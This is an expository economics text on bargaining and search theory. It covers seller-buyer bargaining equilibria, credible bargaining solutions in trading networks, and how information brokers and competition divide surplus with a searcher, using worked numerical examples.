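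A price of about 50 is possible if the seller nearly always returns to the buyer approached last. After a failed round, the seller returns to the high buyer every time and to the low buyer 99.3% of the time, so neither buyer is much afraid of losing the good. With δ = 0.99, the seller asks either buyer for 50.5, and either buyer offers 49.5. If the seller asked the low buyer for 60, that buyer would refuse, because accepting is worth 20 and refusing is worth 29.5. Switching buyers doesn't help the seller, since the average price is 50 with both. If the seller approaches the low buyer first, the good goes to the person who values it less, which wastes 20 of the possible surplus.

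Prices above 80 rely on the threat of delay. Suppose that after the high buyer refuses an offer, the seller spends nine rounds in fruitless talks with the low buyer before returning. With δ = 0.99, this threat lets the seller ask the high buyer for about 91.4. A high buyer who refuses expects to gain 9.5 ten rounds later, which is worth 8.6 today, the same as the gain from accepting.

The seller is willing to carry out this threat because, even at the start of the delay, waiting to return to the high buyer is worth 82.7, while selling to the low buyer during the talks would bring 80. A seller who went back early would also lose, because everyone would then switch to the Markov equilibrium, which is worth 79.2 to the seller. If the players are patient enough, the threat of a longer delay can bring the price close to 100. Abreu and Manea also construct equilibria in which long delays actually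 occur, or in which the low buyer sometimes gets the good.

If chance decides who meets, the seller can't choose to keep bargaining with one buyer or avoid the other. When the low-value buyer's valuation is below 50, the only outcome for patient players is an average price of 50. But when that valuation is 80, the seller's payoff can still be close to 100 or as low as 76.4. Abreu and Manea prove that the payoff can't fall below 65, but leave open whether it can be between 65 and 76.4.

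If both buyers valued the good at 80, the seller would be sure of nearly 80 under random matching. Raising one buyer's value to 100 can therefore make the seller worse off. This is probably because waiting for the high buyer does not waste surplus the way waiting for one of two identical buyers does, which leaves more surplus to use as rewards.

### Why economists assume that traders forget

Most work on these markets is limited to Markov equilibria. Abreu and Manea (2023) adopt the same restriction in *Bargaining and Exclusion with Multiple Buyers* because, they explain, subgame-perfect equilibria usually have little predictive power when more than two players bargain. The restriction lets them answer questions that would otherwise have no definite answer.

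For example, suppose a patient seller has two units of a good, and three buyers each want one, with values of 4, 3 and 1. The seller gets 4 in total, because she can first sell a unit to the third buyer for 1, which leaves the other two competing for the last unit. The first buyer then has to pay 3, because the second would pay that much. Without the third buyer, the seller could expect half of 4 and half of 3, or 3.5 in total. The third buyer therefore affects the outcome even though 1 is less than half of either of the other values.

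In general, suppose the seller has q units, there are more than q buyers, and their values are a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ a₃ and so on. A patient seller's profit in a Markov equilibrium approaches the maximum, over l from 1 to q + 1, of

(a₁ + … + aₗ₋₁)/2 + (aₗ₊₁ + … + a_{q+1}).

In the example, l = 1 gives 3 + 1 = 4, more than the 3 from l = 2 or the 3.5 from l = 3. The formula also implies that a seller can sometimes earn more by selling fewer units. With three units and three buyers who each value a unit at 1, the seller gets half of each value, or 1.5 in total. By committing to sell only two units, the seller can get 2.

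Even Markov equilibria can differ in how likely each buyer is to trade and how much each buyer gains. This happens when the buyers' values are 4, 3 and 1, although all the Markov equilibria then give a patient seller the same profit.

Abreu and Manea (2025) call the restriction to Markov strategies "unappealing without further theoretical justification", because economists routinely rely on history-dependent strategies elsewhere, for example to explain how firms keep prices high in a repeated oligopoly. A Markov model can't describe a seller who stays loyal to a customer after a failed negotiation, or who makes a customer wait for having refused an offer, though both are easy to imagine in a market with few traders. Some economists defend the restriction by assuming that people prefer simpler strategies.

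Abreu and Manea instead look for weaker restrictions that still give the prices the outside option principle predicts. The first is that a failed negotiation with a buyer must not multiply that buyer's chance of getting the good, relative to the other buyer's, by more than some fixed factor. The factor can be any size, but it must stay the same as players become more patient. The loyal seller breaks this rule. After a failed round with the low buyer, the high buyer has less than a 1% chance of trading next, but after a failed round with the high buyer, the seller is certain to return to the high buyer.

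The second restriction is that a seller must not enter talks hoping they will fail. This excludes the nine fruitless rounds with the low buyer. When the seller chooses whom to approach, the two restrictions together bring the price to 80 as players become patient, and the high buyer almost certainly gets the good. Either restriction alone allows other prices. If meetings are random, a different pair of restrictions is needed.

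These restrictions seem easier to judge than a general ban on memory, because one can ask how often sellers in a particular market return to a buyer after a failed negotiation, or whether they ever benefit from a refusal. If either is common, the outside option principle may be a poor guide to prices there.

### Credible outside options in trading networks

A rule can also select a price without describing the bargaining procedure. Rong and Tang's *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks* (January 2026) proposes such a rule for markets in which people can trade only with those they are linked to. The rule starts from a stable outcome, in which no linked buyer and seller could both do better by trading with each other instead.

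Stability alone often doesn't determine how traders divide the surplus. Suppose buyer 1, seller 2, buyer 3 and seller 4 stand in a line in that order. Each can trade only with a neighbour, and each trade creates a surplus of 1. In any stable outcome, buyer 1 trades with seller 2, and buyer 3 trades with seller 4. The only other requirement is that seller 2 and buyer 3 get at least 1 between them, so that they can't both gain by trading with each other instead. The sellers could therefore take the whole surplus in both trades, or the buyers could.

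An older rule, the balanced outcome, gives the two traders in the middle 2/3 each and the two at the ends 1/3 each. Seller 2 gets more than half because seller 2 could leave buyer 1 and offer buyer 3 a slightly better deal. If buyer 3 is getting 2/3, seller 2 could get just under 1/3 by switching. The rule therefore gives seller 2 the first 1/3 and splits the remaining 2/3 equally between seller 2 and buyer 1, which leaves seller 2 with 2/3 and buyer 1 with 1/3.

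Rong and Tang object that this threat is not credible. If seller 2 and buyer 1 broke off their talks, sellers 2 and 4 would compete for buyer 3, and seller 2 would get nothing. Rong and Tang therefore define a trader's outside option as what that trader would get in some stable outcome of the market without the link between the two partners. Both partners' outside options must come from the same stable outcome. Each partner gets his or her outside option, and they split the rest equally. The result must also be stable for the market as a whole. In the line, every outside option is zero, so all four traders get 1/2.

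With one seller and two buyers who value the good at 1, the rule gives the seller the whole surplus, which is the competitive outcome. If the seller got less, the buyer left out would offer more, and stability assumes the seller would accept. In the history-dependent equilibria above, the seller refuses such offers. The rule therefore doesn't explain why traders would avoid those equilibria.

For the buyers with values of 100 and 80, the rule allows any price from 80 to 90. Stability requires the high buyer to pay at least 80. If talks with the high buyer broke down, the seller could get anything up to 80 from the low buyer, and the high buyer would get nothing. Splitting the remaining surplus equally therefore gives the seller at most 80 + ½(100 − 80) = 90. The outside option principle instead predicts a price of 80.

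Rong and Tang prove that every market of this kind has at least one such solution. They also show exactly which divisions the rule selects when every trade creates a surplus of 1. They call a link essential if it is part of every way of pairing traders that maximizes the total surplus. Partners with an essential link must split their surplus equally, while for other partners any stable division is allowed.

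This can leave the price completely undetermined. Suppose two buyers and two sellers are all linked to each other. Each buyer could trade with either seller without reducing the total surplus, so no link is essential. Stability requires only that both sellers charge the same price, and the rule then allows any price from 0 to 1.

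## A searcher who buys information from one broker

In the markets above, buyers know what the good is worth to them, but people looking for a used car or a new employee often don't and may pay for information. Mekonnen and Pakzad-Hurson (2026), in *Competition, Persuasion, and Search*, model a searcher who buys reports from information brokers, such as the companies that sell accident and repair histories of used cars.

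Here the searcher bargains with a single broker, who makes every offer. When two people divide a fixed sum, the one who makes every offer takes the whole surplus if they discount the future at all. The broker also takes the whole surplus if the search cost is high, but if it is low enough, every feasible split is an equilibrium outcome.

The game can continue after the searcher buys a report, whereas Rubinstein's game ends once the players agree. If the searcher learns that the good is poor, she must keep searching and deal with the same broker again. Their expectations about later periods can therefore depend on whether she accepted.

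### What information is worth to a searcher

In each period, the searcher pays a search cost k and draws one good at random. Neither the searcher nor the broker can see the good's quality θ, which is its value to the searcher. The broker chooses the content and price of a report on the good and offers it to the searcher. The searcher buys or refuses the report, and then either takes the good, which ends the game, or moves on to another draw. The searcher can't return to an earlier good, and nobody discounts the future.

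The broker earns money only from selling reports, which cost nothing to produce, and can't make binding promises about later periods. The model leaves out the price of the good. This suits markets where buyers can't negotiate. For example, Carvana, an online used-car dealer, ties its prices to a published guide.

A searcher who never buys a report has no reason to draw more than once, because every unseen good looks the same. This searcher takes the first good and gets

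L = average quality − k.

If full reports were free, the searcher would face the standard search problem that John McCall analysed in 1970. The best rule is to take the first good whose quality is above some cutoff. The cutoff equals the searcher's expected payoff from continuing, which we can call H. At this cutoff, the expected gain from one more draw exactly covers its cost:

k = E[max(θ − H, 0)].

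Suppose that quality is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The average is 1/2, so L = 1/2 − k. A new draw beats H with probability 1 − H, and when it does, it beats H by (1 − H)/2 on average. The condition becomes k = (1 − H)²/2, which gives

H = 1 − √(2k).

At k = 0.05, L is 0.45 and H is about 0.684. A fully informed searcher would take the first good worth more than 0.684. On average, the search would take 3.2 draws and cost 0.158, and the good would be worth 0.842.

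These two payoffs determine which splits are feasible. The searcher can always get L by ignoring the broker, and the broker can't earn less than zero. Together they can't get more than H, because no report is better than full information. The surplus is therefore H − L, or 0.234 at k = 0.05, and the shares in a feasible split may add up to less than that.

### How a pass-fail report divides the surplus

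A report matters to the searcher only through the expected quality of the good after reading it. The broker can group goods or separate them, but the expected qualities after the different possible reports must average to the overall expected quality. Many kinds of report satisfy this condition, but Mekonnen and Pakzad-Hurson show that pass-fail reports are enough to produce every feasible split. A pass-fail report shows only whether the good's quality is above a pass mark x.

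Suppose the searcher buys such a report every period and takes the first good that passes. Write F(x) for the share of goods below the pass mark. The search then lasts 1/(1 − F(x)) periods on average, and the two players together get

average quality of passing goods − k/(1 − F(x)).

This total doesn't depend on the price of the report. It equals H if the pass mark is H, since the searcher then behaves exactly like a fully informed one. If the broker raises the mark, the searcher gets a better good but spends too much finding it. The total falls steadily to L as the mark rises.

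The price then divides the total. Since the searcher pays it once per period until a good passes, the broker's expected revenue is the price multiplied by the expected length of the search. To give the broker a chosen payoff, the price must be

price = (1 − F(x)) × broker's payoff.

For example, let k = 0.05 and suppose that the two should get 0.55 in total, with 0.50 going to the searcher and 0.05 to the broker. Write q for the chance that a good passes. Passing goods are worth 1 − q/2 on average, and finding one costs 0.05/q, so we need

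1 − q/2 − 0.05/q = 0.55.

The strict solution is q = 0.130, which means a pass mark of 0.870. The price is 0.130 × 0.05, or 0.0065. The search lasts 7.7 periods on average, compared with the efficient 3.2. The searcher ends up with a good worth 0.935 but spends 0.385 on the search and another 0.05 on the reports.

The searcher has good reason to follow the reports, because failing goods are worth 0.435 on average, less than the 0.50 that the searcher expects from continuing, and passing goods are worth far more. More generally, for every pass mark that the construction uses, failing goods are worth at most L on average and passing goods more than H. The searcher's continuation payoff always lies between L and H, so the searcher stops at a pass and continues after a fail however the searcher and the broker divide the total.

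Buying the report is also worthwhile. Without it, the searcher could take the unseen good or draw again, and either would yield only 0.45 net of the search cost.

The equation has a second solution, q = 0.770, which gives a pass mark of 0.230. The search then lasts only 1.3 periods, and the searcher too often settles for a poor good. The total is again 0.55. Reports can therefore waste surplus by being too strict or too lenient, although Mekonnen and Pakzad-Hurson's construction uses only strict ones.

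### When the past doesn't matter

None of this explains why the broker would accept 0.05. With stationary strategies, it wouldn't. Suppose the searcher expects a continuation payoff of U, whatever the broker has offered and whatever the searcher has bought. A searcher who refuses today's report can take the unseen good or continue, and so gets

max(average quality, U) − k.

The broker can raise the price until buying is worth no more to the searcher than not buying. Since every period is alike, U must equal the value of not buying, which is either U − k or the average quality minus k. U can't equal U − k, because k is positive, so it must equal the average quality minus k. The searcher therefore gets L, as if there were no broker.

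The broker gets everything above L, so it wants the total to be as large as possible and sets the pass mark at H. Mekonnen, Murra-Anton and Pakzad-Hurson (2023) proved in *Persuaded Search* that this is the only stationary outcome when the players discount the future, and found essentially the same result with search costs. The broker does as well as it could with a binding long-term contract, even though it sells the surplus in small pieces.

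At k = 0.1, the pass mark is 0.553 and each report costs 0.068. The search lasts 2.2 periods on average. The broker gets 0.153 and the searcher gets 0.400.

The broker has to hide some information to achieve this. The searcher expects only 0.40 from continuing, so with a full report the searcher would take a good of quality 0.45 and stop paying for reports. A pass-fail report fails that good along with much worse ones. Failing goods are worth 0.276 on average, so the searcher keeps searching.

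The searcher would pay 0.080 per period for a full report instead of 0.068, but the search would last only 1.7 periods, so the broker would earn 0.133 in total instead of 0.153.

Some employment tests seem to work this way. Mekonnen and colleagues cite David Autor and David Scarborough's 2008 study of one such test. The test produced detailed scores, but in practice low scorers fell into a single group whose members had a 0.08% chance of being hired. The provider already had the detailed scores, so the cost of measuring ability doesn't explain the coarse grouping.

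### Refusing a free report

The searcher can get more if both players' expectations depend on past offers. Mekonnen and Pakzad-Hurson construct an equilibrium for any feasible split, using a plan that includes two other ways the game could continue.

In both futures, the broker gives its reports away and gets nothing. In the good future, the reports have a pass mark of H, so the searcher gets H. In the bad future, the reports are so strict that they don't help the searcher, who gets L.

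1. In each period, the broker makes the offer that produces the split they currently expect. The searcher buys the report and takes the good if it passes.
2. If the broker makes any other offer, the searcher refuses it, and both then expect the good future.
3. If the searcher accepts such an offer anyway, both then expect the bad future.
4. The same rules apply within the good and bad futures. If the searcher refuses a proper offer, expectations don't change.

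In the example with k = 0.05, the broker should charge 0.0065. Suppose it asks for 0.02 instead. The searcher has already paid this period's search cost, so only later costs matter. Accepting is worth 0.493, which includes a 13% chance of a good that passes and an 87% chance of getting 0.45 from continuing in the bad future. Refusing leads to the good future, which is worth 0.684, so the searcher refuses and the broker gets nothing instead of 0.05.

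A better offer might tempt the searcher more, and the best possible offer is a full report for free. A searcher who accepts it takes the good if it is worth more than L and otherwise continues in the bad future. A searcher who refuses can take the unseen good or continue in the good future. Refusing is therefore credible after every offer if

E[max(θ, L)] ≤ max(average quality, H).

If this condition holds, the broker can't earn anything by departing from the plan. If it fails, the broker can offer a full report at a small price, and the searcher will buy it whatever the two expected.

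When quality is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the left-hand side is (1 + L²)/2. The table compares the two sides at several search costs.

| Search cost k | L | H | Accepting a free full report | Refusing it | Equilibrium splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.480 | 0.800 | 0.615 | 0.800 | Every feasible split |
| 0.05 | 0.450 | 0.684 | 0.601 | 0.684 | Every feasible split |
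| 0.08 | 0.420 | 0.600 | 0.588 | 0.600 | Every feasible split |
| 0.10 | 0.400 | 0.553 | 0.580 | 0.553 | One |
| 0.18 | 0.320 | 0.400 | 0.551 | 0.500 | One |

To find the exact threshold, write s for √(2k), so that L = (1 − s²)/2 and H = 1 − s. The two sides are equal when

½ + (1 − s²)²/8 = 1 − s,

which holds at s = √2 − 1. The threshold is therefore

k* = (3 − 2√2)/2, or about 0.086.

Every continuous distribution of quality with no gaps on this range has exactly one such threshold. If searching costs almost nothing, H is close to the best possible quality, and the searcher does better by refusing. If searching costs so much that H is below the average quality, a searcher who refuses does best to take the unseen good, and a free report is always better than that. In between, accepting becomes steadily more attractive relative to refusing as k rises, so the two are equally good at only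 one value of k.

The threshold seems high compared with ordinary search costs. If the best car on the market is worth $10,000 more to a buyer than the worst, and values are evenly spread, k* is about $860 per car considered. At that cost, even a fully informed buyer would look at only 2.4 cars on average. So in this example, the broker is sure of getting the whole surplus only when search costs are high enough that well-informed buyers would search very little.

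### How believable is the threat?

The searcher turns down perfect information, even for free, because both players would treat accepting it as a sign that the broker can get away with breaking the arrangement. Under this arrangement, the searcher also refuses offers that would benefit both players. At k = 0.05, the reports in the example waste 0.134 of the surplus. If the broker offered a report with the efficient pass mark of 0.684, the searcher would refuse it because it isn't the offer they agreed on.

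These threats require less information than the punishments in pairwise markets, where a buyer often had to know about a meeting between two other people. Here, the broker and the searcher both know what the broker offered and whether the searcher bought it.

They are weaker in other respects. In the good future, the broker earns nothing by giving away useful reports, and does it only because the searcher would refuse anything else. The broker is therefore indifferent about carrying out its part, like the players who must propose to get nothing under unanimity. If producing a report cost even a little, the broker would prefer to offer none, so the good future would have to include a price that covers the cost.

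A different problem with the bad future is that the searcher gets L and the broker gets nothing, so both would gain by ignoring what happened and returning to useful reports at a moderate price. If they expected to do this, the searcher would have less to lose by accepting an improper offer. Subgame perfection doesn't exclude the bad future, because it requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone.

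### Why the result is all or nothing

At k = 0.0857, just below the threshold, the searcher's equilibrium payoff can be anything from 0.414 to 0.586. At k = 0.0859, it can only be 0.414. Mekonnen and Pakzad-Hurson use an argument much like Shaked and Sutton's for two-person bargaining to show that the searcher keeps none of the surplus when search costs are even slightly above the threshold.

Suppose the broker gets at least v in every equilibrium. The searcher's future payoff is then at most H − v instead of H. This makes refusing less attractive, so the broker can charge more even when the searcher expects the best possible treatment after a refusal and the worst after an acceptance. The broker's lowest payoff must therefore be higher than v, which reduces the searcher's reward further.

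At k = 0.1, a free full report is worth 0.580 to a searcher who expects the bad future after accepting, while refusing is worth at most 0.553. The broker can therefore sell the report for almost 0.027, and no equilibrium can give the broker less than that.

So the searcher can expect at most 0.526 after a refusal, and the broker can now charge about 0.054 for the report. There is also a 40% chance that the good is worth less than L and the searcher continues, in which case the broker gets at least 0.027 later. Together these raise the broker's guaranteed payoff to 0.065. Repeating the argument raises it to 0.108, 0.129, 0.140 and so on, until it reaches 0.153, the whole surplus.

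Two formulas cover all the steps for any distribution of quality. As long as H − v is at least the average quality, a searcher who refuses does best to continue. The broker can then secure almost

v + F(L)v + E[max(θ, L)] − H.

The last two terms together are positive when k is above k*, so this amount is greater than v.

Once H − v falls below the average quality, a searcher who refuses does best to take the unseen good. The broker can now offer a report with a pass mark of L + v and secure almost

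v + E[max(θ − L − v, 0)] − k.

The last two terms are the expected gain from one more draw, minus its cost, for someone who already has a good worth L + v. By the definition of H, this difference is positive as long as L + v is below H. So the guaranteed payoff keeps growing until v = H − L, and the searcher gets exactly L.

Below the threshold, the argument fails because the broker can't guarantee itself a positive payoff. At k = 0.05, a full report is worth 0.601 to a searcher who expects the bad future, but refusing is worth 0.684, so the broker would have to pay the searcher to take the report. A payoff of zero is therefore a credible punishment, and the broker has no reason to depart from any feasible split.

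Above k*, the searcher therefore can't credibly hold the broker to a payoff between zero and the whole surplus. If it could, it could also hold the broker to zero, because the reward for refusing would be larger and the threat to refuse more credible.

### Payoffs that support one another

The full proof uses a method that Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti developed for repeated games in 1990. The idea is to look for sets of payoffs instead of complete strategies, which must specify what everyone does after every possible history.

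A set of payoff pairs is self-generating if one period of play can produce each pair in it, using only pairs from the same set as continuation payoffs. Given those continuation payoffs, the broker must have no better offer, and the searcher must respond optimally to every offer and every report.

When k is at most k*, the plan above uses three payoff pairs, with the broker's payoff listed first: the agreed split, (0, H) for the good future, and (0, L) for the bad one. If the broker makes the proper offer, the current pair stays in force. After any other offer, the players move to (0, H) or (0, L). These three pairs are enough to make the threats work, so they form a self-generating set. Since the agreed split can be any feasible split, every feasible split is an equilibrium outcome.

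When k is above k*, the largest self-generating set contains only (H − L, L). No other equilibrium payoffs are possible, because the set of all equilibrium payoffs is always self-generating. It is self-generating because, whatever happens in the first period, the players then play an equilibrium of the remaining game, which has the same form as the original.

Mekonnen and Pakzad-Hurson couldn't apply the method unchanged because the value of information to a searcher today depends on what the searcher expects from continuing. In a repeated game, a player's payoff is the sum of what the player earns in each period, and what an action earns today doesn't depend on what will happen tomorrow. At k = 0.05, a full report is worth 0.101 to a searcher who expects 0.45 from continuing, but only 0.05 to one who expects 0.684. The second searcher will probably reject today's good anyway and so has less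 use for information about it.

This also changes the meaning of the minimax payoff. In Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem, one can work it out from a single period of the game before knowing anything about the equilibria. Here, the lowest payoff to which the searcher can hold the broker is

the minimum, over the searcher's optimal responses and the available futures, of the most the broker can earn with any offer.

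The available continuations are themselves equilibria, and which ones are available depends on how severely the searcher can punish the broker. The minimax payoff and the set of equilibria therefore have to be found together. The rising sequence of guaranteed payoffs in the previous part does this by reducing the problem to finding a single number, the broker's lowest equilibrium payoff.

Timing within each period also matters. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti considered players who act simultaneously. Here the searcher sees the offer before responding, so carrying out a threat to refuse must be optimal after every offer. Without that requirement, the searcher could threaten to refuse everything at any search cost, much like player 2 in the two-unit example at the start.

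The absence of discounting creates a more technical difficulty. In a discounted game, it's enough to check that nobody can gain by deviating once, because events in the distant future hardly affect today's payoff. Without discounting, a player might gain by deviating forever even if no shorter deviation is profitable. The search cost rules this out, since a good is worth at most 1 and every further draw costs k. At k = 0.05, the average search lasts at most about 25 periods under the plans that Mekonnen and Pakzad-Hurson construct. A deviation that led to endless searching would cost more than any good is worth, so any profitable deviation must already produce a gain within a limited number of periods.

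### Long-term contracts

The folk theorem depends on the broker selling one report at a time. If the broker could sign a binding contract at the start, it could ask for the whole surplus upfront, promise free full reports for the rest of the search, and commit to offering nothing if the searcher refused. At k = 0.05, the searcher would pay up to 0.234. If the broker asked for slightly less, it would be sure of a sale, so it would get almost the whole surplus in every equilibrium.

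Without commitment, the searcher wouldn't pay this much in advance, because the broker would start charging for reports again in the next period.

Mekonnen and colleagues concluded that the broker gains nothing from long-term commitment, since stationary strategies already give it the whole surplus. This holds when k is above k*. When k is lower, the broker could also end up in an equilibrium that gives it less, which a binding contract would prevent.

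The same point is relevant to a class action against CARFAX, which sells vehicle histories one car at a time. In the case, which ran from 2013 to 2016, the plaintiffs alleged that CARFAX had become a monopoly with 90% of the market for certifying used cars. CARFAX didn't dispute that it had a monopoly, but argued that short-term contracts forced it to keep the quality of its reports high, and it won. In the model, short-term contracts guarantee efficient reports only if search costs are high. If search costs are low, reports can be anything from efficient to useless.

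Some brokers, such as estate agents, are paid only when the search succeeds. Mekonnen and colleagues find that such a broker still takes the whole surplus in a stationary equilibrium. But it wants the searcher to stop sooner, so it uses its reports to persuade the searcher to accept a good rather than keep looking.

### What the searcher already knows

The model also assumes that the searcher knows nothing about a good before buying a report. In practice, an employer can read a candidate's résumé for free. Mekonnen and colleagues add such a public signal to the stationary version of the model and find that the signal can make the search less efficient.

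Suppose that k = 0.1 and that a résumé sometimes shows that a candidate's quality is between 0.45 and 0.55. An efficient search would reject this candidate, because H is 0.553. But the employer expects only 0.40 from continuing to search, so no test result could change the decision to hire, and the employer hires the candidate at once. Without the résumé, the test would have grouped the candidate with much worse ones, and the employer would have kept looking.

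In this example, the résumé leaves the employer's expected payoff at 0.40 and reduces the broker's profit. More informative résumés can raise the employer's payoff but never lower it. The efficiency loss occurs only if the free information makes the searcher too optimistic about goods that aren't quite good enough.

Mekonnen and colleagues connect this with a 2018 study by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, who found that firms that combined tests with résumé screening hired less productive workers than firms that relied on the tests alone. Hoffman and colleagues attributed this to managers' errors and biases. In the model, the same thing could happen even with fully rational managers, though that doesn't make the model the better explanation of what happened in those firms.

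If only the searcher sees the free information, the broker no longer knows how much the searcher will pay. It would have to design offers that lead searchers to reveal this through their choices, and Mekonnen and colleagues leave that case open. The case matters for the folk theorem because the plan above relies on both players knowing exactly how much each offer is worth to the searcher.

The model assumes that the broker sees the result of its own report, but the folk theorem still holds if only the searcher sees it, because the players' expectations in the plan above depend only on the offer and on whether the searcher accepted it. In *Competitive Information Disclosure in Search Markets* (2018), by contrast, where buyers go from one seller to another, it matters a great deal whether sellers can see what buyers already believe.

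### Impatience instead of a search cost

Mekonnen and Pakzad-Hurson say the same mechanism works if the searcher discounts the future instead of facing a search cost. The searcher can then refuse every improper offer if the discounted value of the good future is at least the value of a free full report followed by the bad future.

If drawing is free and quality is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, a searcher who never buys a report gets 1/2. Continuing in the bad future is therefore worth δ/2 today, and the condition for refusing is

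½ + δ²/8 ≤ (1 − √(1 − δ²))/δ.

The right-hand side is the discounted value of searching with free full reports. The condition holds if δ is about 0.88 or more. As in the repeated games at the start, patience makes the threat credible, because a patient searcher loses little by waiting for better reports.

Differences in patience also affect efficiency. In the stationary equilibrium, a broker who is more patient than the searcher makes the search last too long, and the searcher ends up with a better good than in an efficient search. A less patient broker makes the search too short. When they are equally patient, the broker's desire to keep selling reports exactly offsets the searcher's desire to stop, so the stationary outcome is efficient.

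## A searcher who buys information from competing brokers

When the search cost is above k*, a single broker takes the whole surplus, and adding a second broker seems an obvious way to leave the searcher some of it. Buyers of vehicle histories, for instance, can choose between CARFAX and its rival AutoCheck. Mekonnen and Pakzad-Hurson extend their model to any number of brokers. In each period, the brokers simultaneously offer reports on the good just drawn, and each broker chooses the content and price of its report. The searcher buys from at most one of them.

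If players ignore the past, competition drives the price of full information to zero. Suppose two brokers sell the same report at the same positive price. Either can cut the price slightly and win every sale, because the searcher's future prospects don't depend on which broker they buy from today. If the reports are free but leave out something useful, a broker can add it and charge a little. The only stationary outcome is therefore the Bertrand outcome, in which at least two brokers give away full reports, or pass-fail reports that lead to the same choices.

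Proposition 2 shows that brokers giving away full information is an equilibrium outcome at every search cost, since no broker can sell anything while a rival gives full information away. In the uniform example with k = 0.1, the searcher gets 0.553, compared with 0.400 under a monopolist. Total surplus is 0.553 in both cases, so competition seems only to move surplus from brokers to searchers.

### Refusing one broker and buying from another

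History-dependent strategies allow the brokers to collude and also allow much worse outcomes. As with one broker, the players have an agreed split in mind and respond to any departure from it.

1. Every broker offers the same pass-fail report at the same price, which together produce the agreed split. The searcher buys from one of them at random, with probabilities that match the brokers' agreed shares.
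2. If one broker offers something else, the searcher doesn't buy from it. From the next period on, everyone expects the Bertrand outcome, which gives the searcher H.
3. If the searcher buys from that broker anyway, everyone expects reports that are no help, and the searcher gets L.

The threat in step 2 is more believable than the matching threat with one broker, because ordinary price competition leads to the same result. If reports cost something to produce, the price would fall to that cost.

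When search costs are at most k*, the searcher can refuse every offer to punish a broker that deviates, without help from the other brokers. By Proposition 3, every feasible split is then an equilibrium outcome for any number of brokers, just as it is for one.

At k = 0.1, this threat fails against a monopolist, because accepting a free full report is worth 0.580 to the searcher and refusing it is worth only 0.553. With two brokers, the searcher can refuse one and buy from the other. Suppose both are meant to charge the monopoly price of 0.068 for a report with a pass mark of 0.553, but one offers a full report for free. The searcher can turn it down and pay the other broker 0.068. The good passes 45% of the time and is then worth 0.776 on average. If it fails, the searcher moves on to free full reports, worth 0.553. After subtracting the price of the report, refusing the free offer is worth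 0.584, slightly more than the 0.580 from accepting it.

Mekonnen and Pakzad-Hurson call this the searcher's inside option. It differs from an outside option, which is what somebody gets by leaving, because a searcher who refuses one broker's offer still learns about today's good. The table shows the inside option's value under four agreements at k = 0.1.

| Agreement | Pass mark and price | Searcher's payoff | Brokers' joint payoff | Value of buying from the loyal rival |
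|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly terms | 0.553, at 0.068 | 0.400 | 0.153 | 0.584 |
| A compromise | 0.724, at 0.014 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.624 |
| Useless reports | 0.800, free | 0.400 | 0 | 0.622 |
| Bertrand outcome | 0.553, free | 0.553 | 0 | 0.653 |

Every figure in the last column is above 0.580, so the searcher refuses even the best possible offer from a broker that breaks the agreement. Under monopoly terms the margin is small, and a searcher who valued the free report slightly more, or slightly doubted the promised price war, would accept the offer.

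Mekonnen and Pakzad-Hurson assume that the searcher buys at most one report per period, but they show that their results don't depend on this. Buying the same pass-fail report twice gives the searcher no new information. A broker that would gain from having its report combined with a rival's could sell the combination itself, but the searcher would refuse that offer too.

### How far above k* this works

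Two quantities determine whether the searcher will refuse. The first is what a departing broker could charge if it had no rivals:

D = E[max(θ, L)] − max(average quality, H).

This is zero at k* and positive above it. The second is what the searcher gains by buying from a loyal rival instead of refusing everyone. Let q be the chance that a good passes the rival's report and U the searcher's payoff under the agreement. As long as H is at least the average quality, the gain is

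R = q × (average quality of passing goods − H) − price.

The price is q times the brokers' joint payoff, and the average quality of passing goods is the agreed total plus k/q. Substituting both gives

R = k − q(H − U).

The searcher refuses every departure if D is no larger than R.

For a general distribution of quality, Mekonnen and Pakzad-Hurson use a cruder bound that covers many splits at once. The strictest report in their construction is in the "useless reports" row. Before subtracting the price, a searcher who expects H from continuing values every other report in the construction more than this one. Let ε be the lowest value of the strictest report across all search costs above k*.

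Now consider only the splits that give the brokers at most ε between them. No report in the construction passes more than a fraction 1 − F(H) of goods, so the price is at most (1 − F(H))ε. The rival's report is therefore worth at least

ε − (1 − F(H))ε = F(H)ε

after paying for it. The agreement holds if

D ≤ F(H)ε.

At k*, the left side is zero and the right side is positive. Both sides change continuously with k, so the inequality also holds over a range above k*, which ends at the upper threshold k**. By Proposition 4, for any search cost up to k** and two or more brokers, every feasible split that gives the brokers a joint payoff of at most ε is an equilibrium outcome.

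In the uniform example, the strictest report passes a fraction 2k of goods and is worth 2k(√(2k) − k). This rises with k, so ε is its value at k*, about 0.056. The two sides of the inequality meet at

k** ≈ 0.102.

A search cost of 0.1 is just inside the range, with D = 0.027 and F(H)ε = 0.031. Proposition 4 therefore covers every split that gives the brokers at most 0.056 of the 0.153 surplus, including the compromise in the table but not the monopoly terms.

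By the exact formula, R is smallest under monopoly terms, when the searcher gets only L and the report has the efficient pass mark. At k = 0.1, this minimum is 0.1 − 0.447 × 0.153, or about 0.032, which is still more than 0.027. So at this search cost, every feasible split is an equilibrium outcome with two brokers, while only a single split is with one broker. In this example, the same strategies support every feasible split up to a search cost of about 0.108. Mekonnen and Pakzad-Hurson don't determine the whole set of competitive equilibria above k*, and other strategies might support more.

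### What competition changes

Three theorems compare markets with one broker and with several.

By Theorem 1, the total that the players create together can be anything from L to H up to k*, whatever the number of brokers. Above k*, a monopoly always creates H, which is the most a competitive market can create.

By Theorem 2, the searcher's payoff up to k* can also be anything from L to H, for any number of brokers. Above k*, the searcher gets exactly L from a monopolist and at least L from competing brokers.

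Theorem 3 shows that, for any search cost between k* and k**, competition has a region of equilibria in which the total is lower than under monopoly and the searcher's payoff is higher, both by more than some fixed margin. In the compromise in the table, for example, the searcher gets 0.450 instead of 0.400, but the total falls from 0.553 to 0.500 because the reports are too strict and the search lasts 3.6 periods on average instead of 2.2.

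The bargaining power that helps the searcher also causes the inefficiency. A broker can leave the searcher with 0.450 by selling an efficient report at a moderate price or a worse report at a lower price. Once the searcher can refuse any change to the agreement, either arrangement can last.

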